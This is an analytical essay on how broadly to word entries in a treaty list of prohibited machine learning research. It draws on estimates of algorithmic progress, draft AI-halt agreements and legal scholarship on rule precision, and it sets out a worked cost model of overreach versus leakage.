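# How broadly or narrowly to word the entries in a list of prohibited machine learning research

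## Why a limit on AI development might include a list of forbidden research

A list of prohibited research would be one part of an international agreement to halt or slow the development of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, known as frontier AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that argues for such a halt, published a draft agreement in 2025. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) describes the draft's two main measures as controls on AI chips, which let governments cap the computation used for any one system, and restrictions on research. The draft restricts research because better methods let developers achieve more with the same amount of computation, so a cap becomes less effective over time even if everybody obeys it.

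Whoever drafts such restrictions must choose how broadly or narrowly to define what they cover. The reasons for wanting a list, and the difficulty of wording it, both depend on how people build language models.

### Training a small language model

The example here is GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 as the smallest of its GPT-2 language models. These models produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. GPT-2 small has 124 million parameters, which are numbers inside the model that training adjusts. Before training, these numbers are mostly random and the predictions are useless.

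Training is a long series of small corrections. A program feeds the model text in the form of tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each position the model gives a probability for every possible next token. A quantity called the loss measures how badly those probabilities fit the token that really came next. The program then computes the gradient: 124 million numbers, one per parameter, each giving how fast the loss would rise if that parameter went up a little. The optimizer is the rule that turns the gradient into a change of the parameters. In the simplest one, stochastic gradient descent, the program just takes a small step downhill:

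new parameters = old parameters − η × gradient

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Adam, long a standard optimizer for language models, also keeps running averages of past gradients and gives each parameter its own step size. After many thousands of steps on fresh text, the loss is much lower and the model writes passable sentences.

The architecture is the plan of the calculations that use the parameters. It sets how many layers there are, what each layer computes, and how information about one token reaches another. GPT-2 is a transformer, an architecture in which each position in the text can draw directly on all the earlier ones. Many older language models were LSTMs, which go through a text token by token and carry a running memory. An architecture can stay nearly the same while models grow much larger. Willison (2024) quotes Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI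 researcher, as saying that GPT-3 hardly differed from GPT-2 as a model, apart from taking in twice as much text at once. The change was in scale. The GPT-3 models trained on 300 billion tokens, while Karpathy's own reproduction of GPT-2 small used 10 billion.

All of this is pre-training, in which the model predicts ordinary text. In post-training, developers then refine the model for particular tasks, for instance by rewarding correct answers to mathematics problems. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that improvements in general-purpose AI increasingly come from post-training techniques. The report includes in this group techniques that let a model use more computing power while it produces an answer.

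The unit of computation is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, use a standard approximation for the total,

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from about two operations per parameter and token to make the prediction and about four more to compute the gradient. Karpathy's run therefore took 6 × 124 million × 10 billion, or about 7.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. According to Willison, a server with eight A100 chips gets through it in 90 minutes, for $20.

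### What a better method saves

Algorithmic progress means improvements in method that give the same capability for less computation, or more capability for the same computation. The usual measure of a single improvement is its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which it reduces the computation needed to reach a given performance. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) defines the gain of a new method A′ over an old method A as f(C) if training with A′ on C/f(C) FLOP matches the performance of training with A on C FLOP.

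Suppose somebody finds an optimizer with a gain of 3. Training GPT-2 small to its old score would then take a third of the computation, about 2.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, and would take half an hour and cost about $7. Alternatively, the developer could still spend the full $20 and get a better model.

The gain depends on C because some methods help more at large scale than at small. Gundlach and colleagues changed the components of a small transformer one at a time and measured how much computation each change saved. Most single changes, including the choice of optimizer, gave less than a factor of 2. Together, the changes they studied gave a gain of 7.9 over an LSTM, less than the 21.7 expected from multiplying the separate gains. Unlike these small, steady savings, the benefit of switching from LSTM to transformer grew with the size of the training run. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*,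 a 2026 Epoch AI newsletter post, Anson Ho takes two points from Gundlach and colleagues' curves, a gain of 6.3 at 10¹⁵ FLOP and one of 26 at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP.

### How fast a cap on computation weakens

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies three growth rates to estimate that "effective compute" rises roughly tenfold a year. Chips deliver about 1.5 times more computation per dollar each year, spending on them grows about 2.5 times, and better algorithms contribute the rest, about 2.7 times on these figures. A cap on training runs takes away the benefit of cheaper chips and bigger budgets, but not the benefit of better algorithms.

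Barnett, who works at MIRI like Scher, describes two consequences in *The Closing Window* (2026). On the large clusters that inspectors monitor, a dangerous model may fit under the cap, and governments then have to lower the cap. The computation needed for such a model also falls towards what a small, unmonitored cluster can supply, and in the extreme case towards what a single consumer graphics chip can supply. How soon this happens depends on the rate of progress, and the estimates Barnett cites range from 3 to 60 times less computation each year for a fixed capability.

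The low figure comes from Ho and colleagues, who fitted a statistical model to about 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the pre-training computation needed for a set level of performance halved about every eight months (95% confidence interval roughly 5 to 14 months), or fell by about a factor of 3 a year. The high figure comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which covers 2023 to 2025 and includes post-training. For a given score on an index of benchmarks, it draws a line through the models that reached that score with less training computation than any earlier model. The median line gives a factor of 16 a year, and a mean with weights the author chose by judgment gives about 60. His overall estimate was 20.

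The difference greatly affects how long a cap would work. A cap might be set at one hundredth of the computation that a dangerous model needs today. The last column shows, by arithmetic, how long that margin would last if each rate held. The first two rows are pre-training rates that *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) attributes to Gundlach and colleagues.

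| Estimate | Reduction in computation per year | Years until a 100-fold margin is gone |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, small scale | 1.5× | 11.4 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, frontier scale | 2.5× | 5.0 |
| Ho and colleagues | 3× | 4.2 |
| Epoch AI (Anson Ho's best guess) | 10× | 2.0 |
| MIRI, median | 16× | 1.7 |
| MIRI, weighted mean | 60× | 1.1 |

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The MIRI figures measure catch-up, which is how quickly others can reach an existing capability with less computation. Catching up is easier than leading, partly because of distillation, in which a small model trains on the output of a large one. Anson Ho cites DistilBERT, a distilled copy of the language model BERT, which kept 97% of the original's capability for 3% of the computation. But he also points out that distillation does not produce capabilities beyond those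 of the larger model. Under a halt, nobody could lawfully train a larger model to distill from, so these savings would presumably shrink once small models had caught up with the best existing ones. The fastest rates in the table therefore probably would not last long after an agreement took effect.

The data are also thin. In the results table of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, the yearly factor ranges from about 2 at one score level to about 30,000 at another, and a few of the lines are based on only two models. A commenter on the post thought this suggested the method was unreliable, and suspected that two models notorious for wasteful training, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, were responsible for the result. When the author reran the analysis without them, the weighted mean fell from 57 to 44 but the median stayed at 16, which is a reason to prefer the median.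 The choice of benchmark and score also affects the older estimates. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* notes that an easy target makes algorithms look unimportant, since early models could reach it with a bit more computation, while a hard one makes algorithms look responsible for nearly all the progress.

Some figures combine algorithmic progress with other savings. Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy's calculation that the cost of training a GPT-2-level model fell from about $43,000 in 2019 to $73 in 2026, a factor of 600. Cheaper hardware accounts for some of that fall. In the same figures, chip-hours fell from 5,376 to about 24, a factor of 220, and the newer chips do more work per hour, so the saving in FLOP must be smaller still. Cunningham and colleagues credit algorithms with a 700-fold fall in the training time for GPT-2-level loss over the same seven years. That looks too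 high compared with Karpathy's chip-hours, though he measured a benchmark score rather than loss.

It is also hard to say what counts as an algorithm, which makes a list harder to write. Anson Ho now suspects that better training data, more than better algorithms, accounts for most of the measured savings. His best guess for the savings is a factor of 10 a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. He concedes that a critique by Parker Whitfill, an economist, could cut the growth rate in his own 2024 paper as much as ninefold. A factor of several per year seems a reasonable estimate, but the evidence does not support a more exact one.

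### Whether to restrict research at all

One argument against restricting research is that a cap on computation may achieve most of the intended effect by itself. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and found that training computation explains 80–90% of performance at the frontier. Over that period, the computation used to train the top models grew nearly 5,000-fold, while progress in methods shared by all developers was equivalent to a 7.5-fold increase in computation. Gundlach and colleagues estimate by extrapolation that two changes whose benefits depend on scale, the move to transformers and a better balance between model size and training data, make up 88% of the gains they could account for (on a logarithmic scale). If methods like these help mainly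 in ever larger training runs, a cap on the size of those runs also holds back algorithmic progress.

This is good evidence that a cap would slow the frontier quickly, but weaker evidence that the level of capability reachable under the cap would stay fixed. The 80–90% figure describes a period when computation grew very rapidly. Under a cap that growth would stop, so any further progress would have to come from methods and data. In the same study, the computation needed for a fixed, modest score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning fell 50-fold among major developers, and nearly 8,000-fold when small developers were included.

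Enforcement is the harder objection to answer. Scher, who favours restrictions, reports that about half of the innovations behind two recent models needed less computing capacity than eight H100 chips provide, and he knows of no mechanism that could reliably find all clusters of that size. Governments would have to monitor people instead. The 28 possible mechanisms he lists include interviews with researchers, monitoring software on their work computers, search warrants and lie detectors, which would clearly reduce privacy. AI systems that do research themselves would be even harder to detect. But Scher estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people are able to advance the frontier, and many ideas need large, visible experiments to show whether they work at scale. He guesses that making the research a crime would cut the effort going into it to between 1% and 10% of its earlier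 level, though he calls this figure speculative.

A ban on research can also harm science. The mathematics of optimization predates language models, and engineers, statisticians and medical researchers use much of it. A ban that covered their work would forbid much research that has no bearing on frontier AI.

The case for restricting research rests on the arithmetic in the table and the fact that nobody can take back a published method. Barnett classes continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, whereas a government can in principle loosen or tighten a cap. He concludes that any restraint longer than a few months would probably require some restrictions on research. "A few months" assumes either a small margin between the cap and the danger or a rate near the top of his range. With a hundredfold margin and a rate of 3, a cap alone would be enough for about four years.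 For a halt meant to last a decade, his conclusion holds at every rate in the table except the slowest, which describes only small-scale pre-training.

Neither Barnett nor Scher supplies a list of forbidden research. Barnett would like restrictions that aim narrowly at research into general AI capabilities but leaves their exact scope to others, and Scher explicitly sets the question aside. Yet researchers need specific wording to decide whether an experiment is lawful. If an entry (one item on the list, with the wording that defines what it covers) read "optimization methods", an engineer who improves a program for scheduling trains might be breaking the law. Under a narrower entry, such as "second-order optimizers for transformers", meaning optimizers that also use information about how the gradient itself changes, a new optimizer that works some other way would be legal as soon as it was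 invented. If governments do decide to list research, they will have to choose how detailed each entry should be.

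## Levels of detail, and what an entry can name

The granularity of an entry is how finely it divides research. A field-level entry names an area of study, such as "optimization methods". A family-level entry names a group of techniques by a feature they share, such as a mathematical form. A technique-level entry names a specific method, often together with the type of model that uses it.

### One subject at five levels

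Mathematical optimization is the study of how to find the values that make a quantity as small or as large as possible. The quantity can be an airline's fuel bill or a language model's loss. Training neural networks, the class of models that includes transformers and LSTMs, is one of its many applications.

Many optimizers for neural networks precondition the gradient, which means that they multiply it by a matrix P before taking a step:

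new parameters = old parameters − η × P × gradient

P is a square table of numbers with one row and one column for each parameter. Stochastic gradient descent doesn't use P. Adam's separate step sizes are equivalent to a P with nonzero numbers only on the diagonal. In Newton's method, the classic second-order method, P is the inverse of the Hessian, a table of how fast each component of the gradient changes as each parameter changes. For GPT-2 small, the Hessian would have 124 million × 124 million entries, or about 1.5 × 10¹⁶, so second-order optimizers for language models have to approximate it. Shampoo, a 2018 algorithm, uses two much smaller tables for each block of parameters. For a block of 768 × 3,072 parameters in GPT-2 small, the two tables hold about 10 million numbers, compared with 5.6 trillion for a full P.

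A list could forbid work on this subject at any of five levels of detail. The table shows which of four research projects each entry would cover. Each entry keeps the limits of those above it. Without those limits, "optimizers that precondition the gradient" would also cover a statistician's use of Newton's method to fit an ordinary regression model.

| Entry | Level | Better solver for train timetables | New learning-rate schedule for neural networks | New variant of Adam | New second-order optimizer for transformers |
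|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical optimization | Field | Illegal | Illegal | Illegal | Illegal |
| Training methods for neural networks | Field | Legal | Illegal | Illegal | Illegal |
| Optimizers that precondition the gradient | Family | Legal | Legal | Illegal | Illegal |
| Second-order optimizers for transformers | Technique | Legal | Legal | Legal | Illegal |
| Shampoo | Technique | Legal | Legal | Legal | Legal, unless it is a form of Shampoo |

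The levels overlap. The entry "second-order optimizers for transformers" covers several algorithms, so one could also call it a small family. It counts as technique-level here because it specifies both the kind of method and the kind of model. Even an entry that names a single algorithm, such as Shampoo, leaves some doubt, because somebody has to decide how much the algorithm can change before it becomes a different one.

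### Broad entries can be precise, and narrow ones vague

An entry is vague if well-informed people who know all the facts about a project still disagree about whether the entry covers it. A vague entry can cover a lot of research or only a little.

A ban on all new AI training would be extremely broad but fairly precise. Scher suggests that inspectors could enforce it partly by using signs such as power draw and memory use to classify what chips are doing, because they would only have to distinguish training from inference (running a finished model). He doubts that most realistic definitions of forbidden research would be as easy to apply.

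"Second-order optimizers for transformers" is much narrower but vaguer. Shampoo builds its tables from products of past gradients and never directly measures how the gradient changes, but many researchers still call it second-order. Whether the entry covers Shampoo depends on which usage a court accepts, and a similar dispute could arise over Muon, a newer optimizer. The wording "any optimizer for neural networks whose matrix P has nonzero numbers off the diagonal" covers more methods and more types of model, but it clearly includes Shampoo and excludes Adam. A drafter who wants clarity therefore needs a better test, which a narrower entry may not provide.

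### Subject, mechanism, effect or purpose

Entries also differ in what they name. The entry about numbers off the diagonal names a mechanism (how a method works), while "research on optimizers" names a subject. An entry could also name an effect, such as "methods that reduce the computation needed for a given capability", or a purpose, such as "work intended to make frontier models cheaper to train".

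Each of these can be broad or narrow. "Any method that trains GPT-2 small to its 2019 score with less than 10¹⁸ FLOP" names an effect, and it is specific and precise even though it mentions no technique. The evidence an inspector needs depends on the kind of entry. For a subject, a project description may be enough. An inspector can identify a mechanism from the code, and the automated code review that Scher proposes would report, for instance, that a program implements a novel training algorithm. A purpose requires evidence of intent, such as memos and interviews, and an effect requires a measurement.

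One of Scher's examples combines two of these kinds. To prevent AI systems that could automate AI research, he suggests that an agreement might cap code at 5% of a model's training data and require the finished model to score below a limit on tests of AI research skill. Inspectors could check the cap on code by identifying and classifying the training data. The limit on skill is harder to check, because a low score may only mean that the testers failed to bring out what the model can do, and Scher notes that nobody can currently put an upper bound on a model's capabilities.

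### Two drafts of Article VIII

Two published drafts show how these choices look in treaty language. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The book argues that artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, would lead to human extinction if built with anything like current techniques. The treaty's drafters offer it as an illustration and say they are not policymakers. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues published a different version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, in November 2025. Both drafts cover research in Article VIII, and both leave it to a division of the treaty's technical body to sort restricted research into work that governments monitor and work that they ban.

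In the book's draft, *Article VIII* restricts research that meets any one of five conditions. The most important covers improvements to "the methods used to create frontier models" if they would improve capabilities or "the efficiency of AI development, deployment, or use". It sets no minimum improvement, so it covers an optimizer that saves 1% of the computation. Another condition covers all research into AI paradigms other than machine learning, whether or not it improves anything. The other three cover training that is spread over many sites or suited to consumer hardware, the manufacture of AI chips, and chip design. The article has no exemption for applications, so a hospital team that improved Adam while training a model to read X-rays would apparently be doing restricted research.

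Scher and colleagues restrict much less. Their Article VIII opens by limiting the restrictions to research that would "materially advance toward ASI" or undermine verification. Improvements to training methods for general-purpose AI are restricted only if they would "significantly increase" capabilities toward superintelligent performance or "dramatically reduce" the computing resources needed. The article can still cover other paradigms, but the opening limit now applies to them too. The draft also permits and encourages work on applications such as drug discovery and climate modelling.

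MIRI's 2026 *Summary* of the agreement lists medical diagnosis, scientific discovery and industrial automation as permitted, but the article itself exempts applications only if the work does not advance general cognitive capabilities. The hospital team is therefore exempt if its optimizer helps only with X-rays, but perhaps not if the same optimizer also helps language models. "Scientific discovery" is especially uncertain, since AI research is itself a science.

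The two drafts also treat decentralized training differently. The book's wording covers decentralized training methods in general, which on a plain reading includes methods that let several hospitals train a shared model without pooling patient records. Scher and colleagues cover decentralized methods only if they would enable ASI development outside monitored facilities or are specifically optimized to evade the limits on computation. The first condition is an effect, and the second is close to a purpose, which is hard to prove. For training runs that exceed the limits without authorization, both drafts avoid this problem because they contain a presumption that the aim was to create ASI, but neither has a matching presumption for research.

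| Item | Level | What it names |
|---|---|---|
| Book: improvements to methods used to create frontier models | Field | A subject, plus an effect of any size |
| Book: AI paradigms beyond machine learning | Field | A subject |
| Book: decentralized training, or training suited to consumer hardware | Family | A mechanism or an intended use |
| November: improvements to training methods for general-purpose AI | Field | A subject, plus a large effect |
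| November: decentralized training that would escape monitoring | Family | A mechanism, plus an effect or purpose |
| Both: manufacture of AI chips, and design of better ones | Field | A subject, plus an effect of any size |

Neither Article VIII has an item at the technique level. The items on training methods and on AI paradigms are about as broad as "training methods for neural networks" in the earlier table, or broader. Scher and colleagues narrowed the book's version mainly by requiring larger effects.

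### A definition without a use, and a list of permitted techniques

Some more specific terms appear in the definitions. Under *Article II* of the book's draft, the methods used to create frontier models include architectures, optimizers, tokenizer methods (ways of cutting text into tokens), data curation, data generation, ways of dividing the work among chips, and training algorithms. Most of these are large families. "Optimizers", for example, is narrower than "training methods for neural networks" but broader than "optimizers that precondition the gradient". The article explicitly does not limit the term to these examples and adds that new methods may appear, so the examples help a reader understand the entry but do not narrow it.

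Scher and colleagues keep this definition in their Article II, but no other article in their draft uses the defined term. Article VIII refers instead to "methods for training general-purpose AI systems", which the draft does not define. The change may be an oversight, and it matters most for data. The book's wording clearly covers a better way of filtering web text, but under the November wording a lawyer could argue that filtering happens before training and so is not a method for training. If Anson Ho is right that better data accounts for most of the measured savings in computation, that argument could exempt a large share of progress.

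Both versions of the definition leave out methods that do not change a model's parameters, such as prompting (choosing the instructions given to a model). The book's entry mentions efficiency of "use", but it seems not to cover software that runs an unchanged model faster. Scher and colleagues' notes on Article VIII do include inference among the areas where research must stop, although the article itself mentions only training. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a new prompting method could make an old model perform much better, and in their draft they ask the technical body to watch for this.

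The November draft adds an AI Technique Whitelist, which is absent from the book's definitions. Training runs above 10²² FLOP may use only techniques on this list, and inspectors check the code before a run starts. Because the list grants permission, broader entries make the rules looser. An entry for "optimizers" would make every future optimizer legal in large runs, whereas "Adam" would allow only Adam. A narrow whitelist entry also keeps out methods that nobody has thought of yet, which a narrow prohibition cannot do. The draft gives no sample entries, but a whitelist would presumably have to name fairly specific techniques to be useful.

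The whitelist does not determine what researchers may study. Training runs below 10²² FLOP, about a week's work for 16 H100 chips, need no approval. Karpathy's reproduction of GPT-2 small used less than a thousandth of that. Somebody could therefore test a new optimizer on GPT-2 small without breaking any rule about training runs, and only Article VIII would determine whether the experiment was legal.

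### How large an effect, and who can know it

Suppose the new optimizer uses a matrix P with nonzero numbers off the diagonal. If an entry names this mechanism, the optimizer's inventor can see from her code that the work is illegal before she runs anything. Under the November draft, she has to estimate how much computation the optimizer will save and decide whether that saving is "dramatic".

The draft does not put a number on "dramatic". Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer reduced the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. If "dramatic" means about that much, the entry would miss most individual advances, because most of the single changes that Gundlach and colleagues measured reduced computation by less than a factor of 2. Yet five successive improvements of a factor of 1.5 would multiply to 7.6 if their gains did not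 overlap. This steady accumulation is Scher and colleagues' first reason for restricting research. In their notes on the article, they accordingly call for a prohibition on all research that might make AI more capable or cheaper to train, which is closer to the book's wording than to the article's.

The phrase "required to develop such systems" is also ambiguous. If "such systems" means general-purpose AI, researchers can at least measure a reduction in resources on existing models. But the phrase could also mean systems with superintelligent performance, and since nobody has built one, there is no baseline to measure a reduction against.

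A number would remove the vagueness, but the inventor of an optimizer would still not know its gain before the experiment, and a small experiment may mislead her in either direction. Scher reports that many ideas that do well in small tests scale poorly. Gundlach and colleagues found the opposite for the change from LSTM to transformer, which saved more in larger runs. Finding out whether a method has a forbidden effect at large scale may therefore require running the experiment that the agreement is supposed to prevent.

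Scher and colleagues accept this point for training. In their notes on Article IV, which limits the size of training runs, they say they would prefer to base the limit on the finished model's abilities, but they use computation because no one can confidently predict those abilities before training. They add that numerical caps in treaties prevent disputes over how to interpret qualitative language. Both reasons seem to apply equally to research, where the draft relies on the words "significantly", "dramatically" and "materially".

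Failed experiments are a problem too. If the optimizer saves nothing, it is not an improvement, so on a literal reading the inventor did nothing wrong. If it saves a factor of 10, she has already done the research by the time anybody can establish the offence. A government could punish the attempt, but then the entry would in practice depend on purpose. Scher proposes that researchers register their plans so that an official can classify each project before it begins. They would at least know whether the project was allowed, but the official would still be guessing, and Scher calls it "inherently difficult" to predict the effects of research.

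Effects are still a useful criterion. The agreement is concerned with them, and an entry that names them allows work in the same field that does not advance AI capabilities. Effects are also much easier to assess after the research is done. For a technique that has been public for years, the technical body could look at measured gains at several scales before deciding whether to whitelist it.

### Why the drafters kept the wording open

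Scher and colleagues give their main reason for defining AI broadly in a note on the definition. They write that a narrow definition would be easier to craft if AI were always going to mean today's large language models, but that prohibiting only machine learning might encourage researchers to develop a different approach that did not technically meet the definition. Their examples include brain-inspired AI and "GOFAI" ("good old-fashioned AI", which works with explicit rules and symbols). Such an approach might also need so much less computing power that the controls on chips would not stop it. They hope the restrictions can be narrow relative to science as a whole, even if they have to be somewhat broad within AI, and they expect the technical body to clarify and change the boundaries as conditions change.

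These are good reasons not to rely on a list of named techniques, but it doesn't follow that the entries should name effects, because an entry that names a whole field also covers methods that do not exist yet. The book's entry on other paradigms covers such methods, but it also covers rule-based planning software that poses no danger.

The choice also determines how the list treats research whose effect is unknown. Scher and colleagues cite the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 as a precedent. The Act restricted all data on a few subjects, including the manufacture of atomic weapons, unless the Atomic Energy Commission decided that publication would do no harm. Information of unknown importance therefore stayed secret. The November draft restricts only research that would have a sufficiently large effect, so an experiment with an unknown effect would be legal unless the technical body ruled otherwise.

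## Measuring overreach and leakage

A list of prohibited research will misclassify some projects whose effect on general AI capabilities is unknown, however it treats them. Overreach is research that an entry covers even though it does not advance those capabilities. Leakage is research that advances them but that no entry covers.

To count them, an analyst could take all the machine learning projects that started in one year, wait for the results, and sort the projects. If A is the set of projects that advanced capabilities and C is the set that the list covered, then

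overreach = number of projects in C but not in A

leakage = number of projects in A but not in C

A single entry can cause overreach, but leakage depends on the whole list because a project leaks only if no entry covers it. As long as researchers' plans stay the same, adding or widening an entry can reduce leakage and increase overreach, but it cannot increase leakage or reduce overreach.

Computer scientists express the same errors as shares when they test search engines. Precision is the share of covered projects that advance capabilities, and recall is the share of capability-advancing projects that the list covers:

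precision = number in both A and C ÷ number in C

recall = number in both A and C ÷ number in A

In this invented example, researchers start 1,000 projects in a year, and 50 of them advance capabilities. A drafter compares three lists, each with a single entry.

| Entry | Projects covered | Of these, capability-advancing | Overreach | Leakage | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field | 600 | 48 | 552 | 2 | 8% | 96% |
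| Family | 100 | 42 | 58 | 8 | 42% | 84% |
| Technique | 20 | 18 | 2 | 32 | 90% | 36% |

The field entry catches nearly every project it should, but its precision is hardly better than the 5% that choosing projects at random would give. Precision also depends on which projects the analyst counts. If the analyst counted another 400 harmless projects in statistics and engineering that the field entry covers, precision would fall to 4.8% while recall stayed at 96%.

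Lawyers use "precision" to mean how clear or detailed a rule is. A perfectly clear entry can still have very low precision in the statistical sense.

### What legal scholars add

Legal scholars have studied a similar choice for fifty years. In *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking*, which later work builds on, Ehrlich and Posner (1974) treated more detail in a rule as worth having only while its benefits exceed its costs.

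In *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (1983), Diver splits the quality of a rule into three parts. A rule is transparent if its words have a settled meaning for the people it addresses, accessible if they can apply it without much effort, and congruent if it produces the results the rulemaker wanted. His example is a rule on when airline pilots must retire. "No one may fly after their sixtieth birthday" is transparent, but it grounds many safe pilots and may keep some dangerous ones in the air. "No one may fly who poses an unreasonable risk of an accident" sounds congruent, but people will disagree about what it means. Tables that combine age, eyesight, blood pressure and flying hours might be transparent and congruent, but they would be hard to apply.

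On a research list, the entry "Any optimizer for neural networks whose matrix P has nonzero numbers off the diagonal" works like the age limit. The November draft's phrase "materially advance toward ASI" works like "unreasonable risk", and a catalogue of several hundred techniques would resemble the tables.

Diver then adds up four drawbacks of a rule: evasion, over- and under-inclusiveness, the effort of writing it, and the effort of applying it. Over- and under-inclusiveness correspond to overreach and leakage. He points out that they arise in a clear rule because its writer drew the line in the wrong place, and in a vague rule because people misread it, even if its wording matches its purpose exactly. The counts in the invented example therefore have to describe how officials and researchers would apply each entry in practice, and a vague entry may do worse than its wording suggests.

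Diver also describes an experiment that could measure this, in which a rulemaker gives hypothetical cases to a random sample of the people whom the rule addresses. The share of answers that match the rulemaker's own measures congruence, the respondents' agreement with each other measures transparency, and the average time they take to answer measures accessibility. Diver warns that these measures are expensive proxies for the three qualities. Still, the technical body could test draft entries this way fairly cheaply if it used descriptions of old projects whose effects are known.

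Two of Diver's generalizations have opposite implications for a research treaty. He expects clear rules where people can easily hide violations, as in overfishing or the transport of hazardous chemicals, and research on a few chips is easy to hide. But he also expects vague rules when many parties with different values have to agree on a text, especially if a smaller group will fill in the details later. A treaty between states fits that description well, so negotiators may settle on words such as "significantly" and "dramatically" even if researchers need clearer ones.

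*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) separates how detailed a law is from when its content is decided. A rule's content is decided before people act, and a standard's is decided afterwards, when somebody judges what they did. *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 1997) gives the example of a water pollution law, which can either list the hazardous substances that nobody may release or forbid releasing "hazardous substances" and leave a court to decide which ones those are. The list takes more work to write, but the general phrase takes more work to interpret and apply, and the technical body would have to repeat that work for each of the 1,000 projects.

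A good written rule might take account of more facts about a project than a busy official applying a standard would. An official who has to judge 1,000 research plans a year will probably rely on a few crude signs. According to Kaplow, the argument that standards are more accurate because officials can consider everything about a project assumes that officials have almost unlimited resources.

Kaplow uses "precision" to mean how finely a law distinguishes between kinds of behaviour, not how little it covers. A ban on all training methods for neural networks with twenty exemptions is about as detailed as a list of twenty forbidden techniques, yet it covers far more. A drafter can therefore reduce the overreach of a broad entry by adding exemptions or by replacing it with a narrow one. Kaplow finds that detail is most valuable when some acts do far more harm than others and people can easily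 find out which kind theirs is. Research projects do vary in harm, but it can be hard to find out how harmful one is, as with the new optimizer whose inventor cannot know its gain in advance.

A long list need not burden everyone. Kaplow notes that under detailed rules on routes for hazardous cargo, most drivers ignore the details, and the few who regularly carry such cargo learn them. Similarly, a hundred entries on optimizers would mainly concern people who design optimizers.

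Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, derives six requirements for legal definitions, mostly from European and American law. A definition must not be over-inclusive or under-inclusive, must be precise (in the sense of clear) and understandable, and should be practicable and flexible. He bases the ban on over-inclusiveness on the principle of proportionality, under which European Union measures may not go further than their objectives require. A court could therefore strike down an overly broad entry, even if that entry would do less harm overall than a narrower one.

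Schuett concludes that definitions naming a technical approach, such as reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, are both over-inclusive and under-inclusive. Some systems that use the approach are harmless, such as game-playing programs, and no single approach accounts for all the relevant risks. Listing many approaches to cover more of the risks would probably also capture more harmless systems. He thinks it is easy, however, to tell whether a system uses a given approach. That seems too optimistic for a research list, given the disagreement about whether Shampoo counts as second-order.

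Schuett's remedy is to combine conditions, as in "facial recognition systems for law enforcement purposes based on supervised learning". Each added condition can only shrink what an entry covers, so it may reduce overreach but cannot reduce leakage. He advises against relying only on technical approaches for artificial general intelligence, because nobody knows which approach would produce it.

His verdicts are mostly yes or no, which he defends by saying that courts have to decide that way. But each of the three entries in the invented example is both over-inclusive and under-inclusive, so a drafter choosing among them needs to know how much each error matters.

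### Putting a price on the errors

Suppose that blocking a harmless project costs 1 unit and missing a capability-advancing project costs k units. The total cost of a list is then

total cost = overreach + k × leakage

The table gives this total for the three entries, along with the two extremes of having no list and forbidding all 1,000 projects.

| List | Total cost | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 100 | k = 300 |
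|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No list | 50k | 50 | 500 | 5,000 | 15,000 |
| Technique entry | 2 + 32k | 34 | 322 | 3,202 | 9,602 |
| Family entry | 58 + 8k | 66 | 138 | 858 | 2,458 |
| Field entry | 552 + 2k | 554 | 572 | 752 | 1,152 |
| Ban on everything | 950 | 950 | 950 | 950 | 950 |

The technique entry is best when k, the number of blocked harmless projects that are as bad as one missed capability-advancing project, is below about 2.3. The family entry is best from there to about 82, and the field entry is best above that. Moving from the technique entry to the family entry blocks 56 more harmless projects and catches 24 more capability-advancing ones, or about 2.3 blocked for each extra catch. Moving from the family entry to the field entry blocks another 494 and catches 6 more, or about 82 for each.

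By the same reasoning, a drafter should forbid everything if k is above 199 and have no list if k is below about 0.1.

The family entry is the best choice over a wide range of k only because the invented numbers make it a good compromise. If it caught 20 capability-advancing projects instead of 42, with the same overreach of 58, it would never be the best choice. The technique entry would be best up to a k of about 18, and the field entry above that.

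### Where the model can go wrong

The formula assumes that harms add up, so the thirtieth leaked project does as much damage as the first. But improvements in method tend to multiply. Suppose the 50 capability-advancing projects together reduce the computation needed for a given capability tenfold each year, which is Anson Ho's best guess for the overall rate, and that each contributes equally. If a cap on computation starts with a hundredfold margin, that margin lasts 2 years without a list, about 3 years with the technique entry, 12.5 years with the family entry and 50 years with the field entry. If the danger begins only when the margin is gone, leakage does little harm until then and enormous harm afterwards. The technique entry would then be enough for a three-year halt and the family entry for a ten-year halt, but a twenty-year halt would need the field entry. The choice would depend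 mainly on how long the halt must last, and the exact value of k would hardly matter. These periods would be longer if the gains overlapped, as Gundlach and colleagues found for changes to a small transformer, or if officials added leaked methods to the list.

The total loss from overreach may also differ from the sum of the losses from individual blocked projects. It could be greater if a field entry closed whole university departments, because students would no longer learn the subject. Doubling the loss for each project that the field entry blocks, but not for those blocked by the other two entries, raises the upper boundary from 82 to 174. The total loss could be smaller if blocked researchers found other useful work. If that work recovers half the value of each blocked project, the two boundaries fall to about 1.2 and 41.

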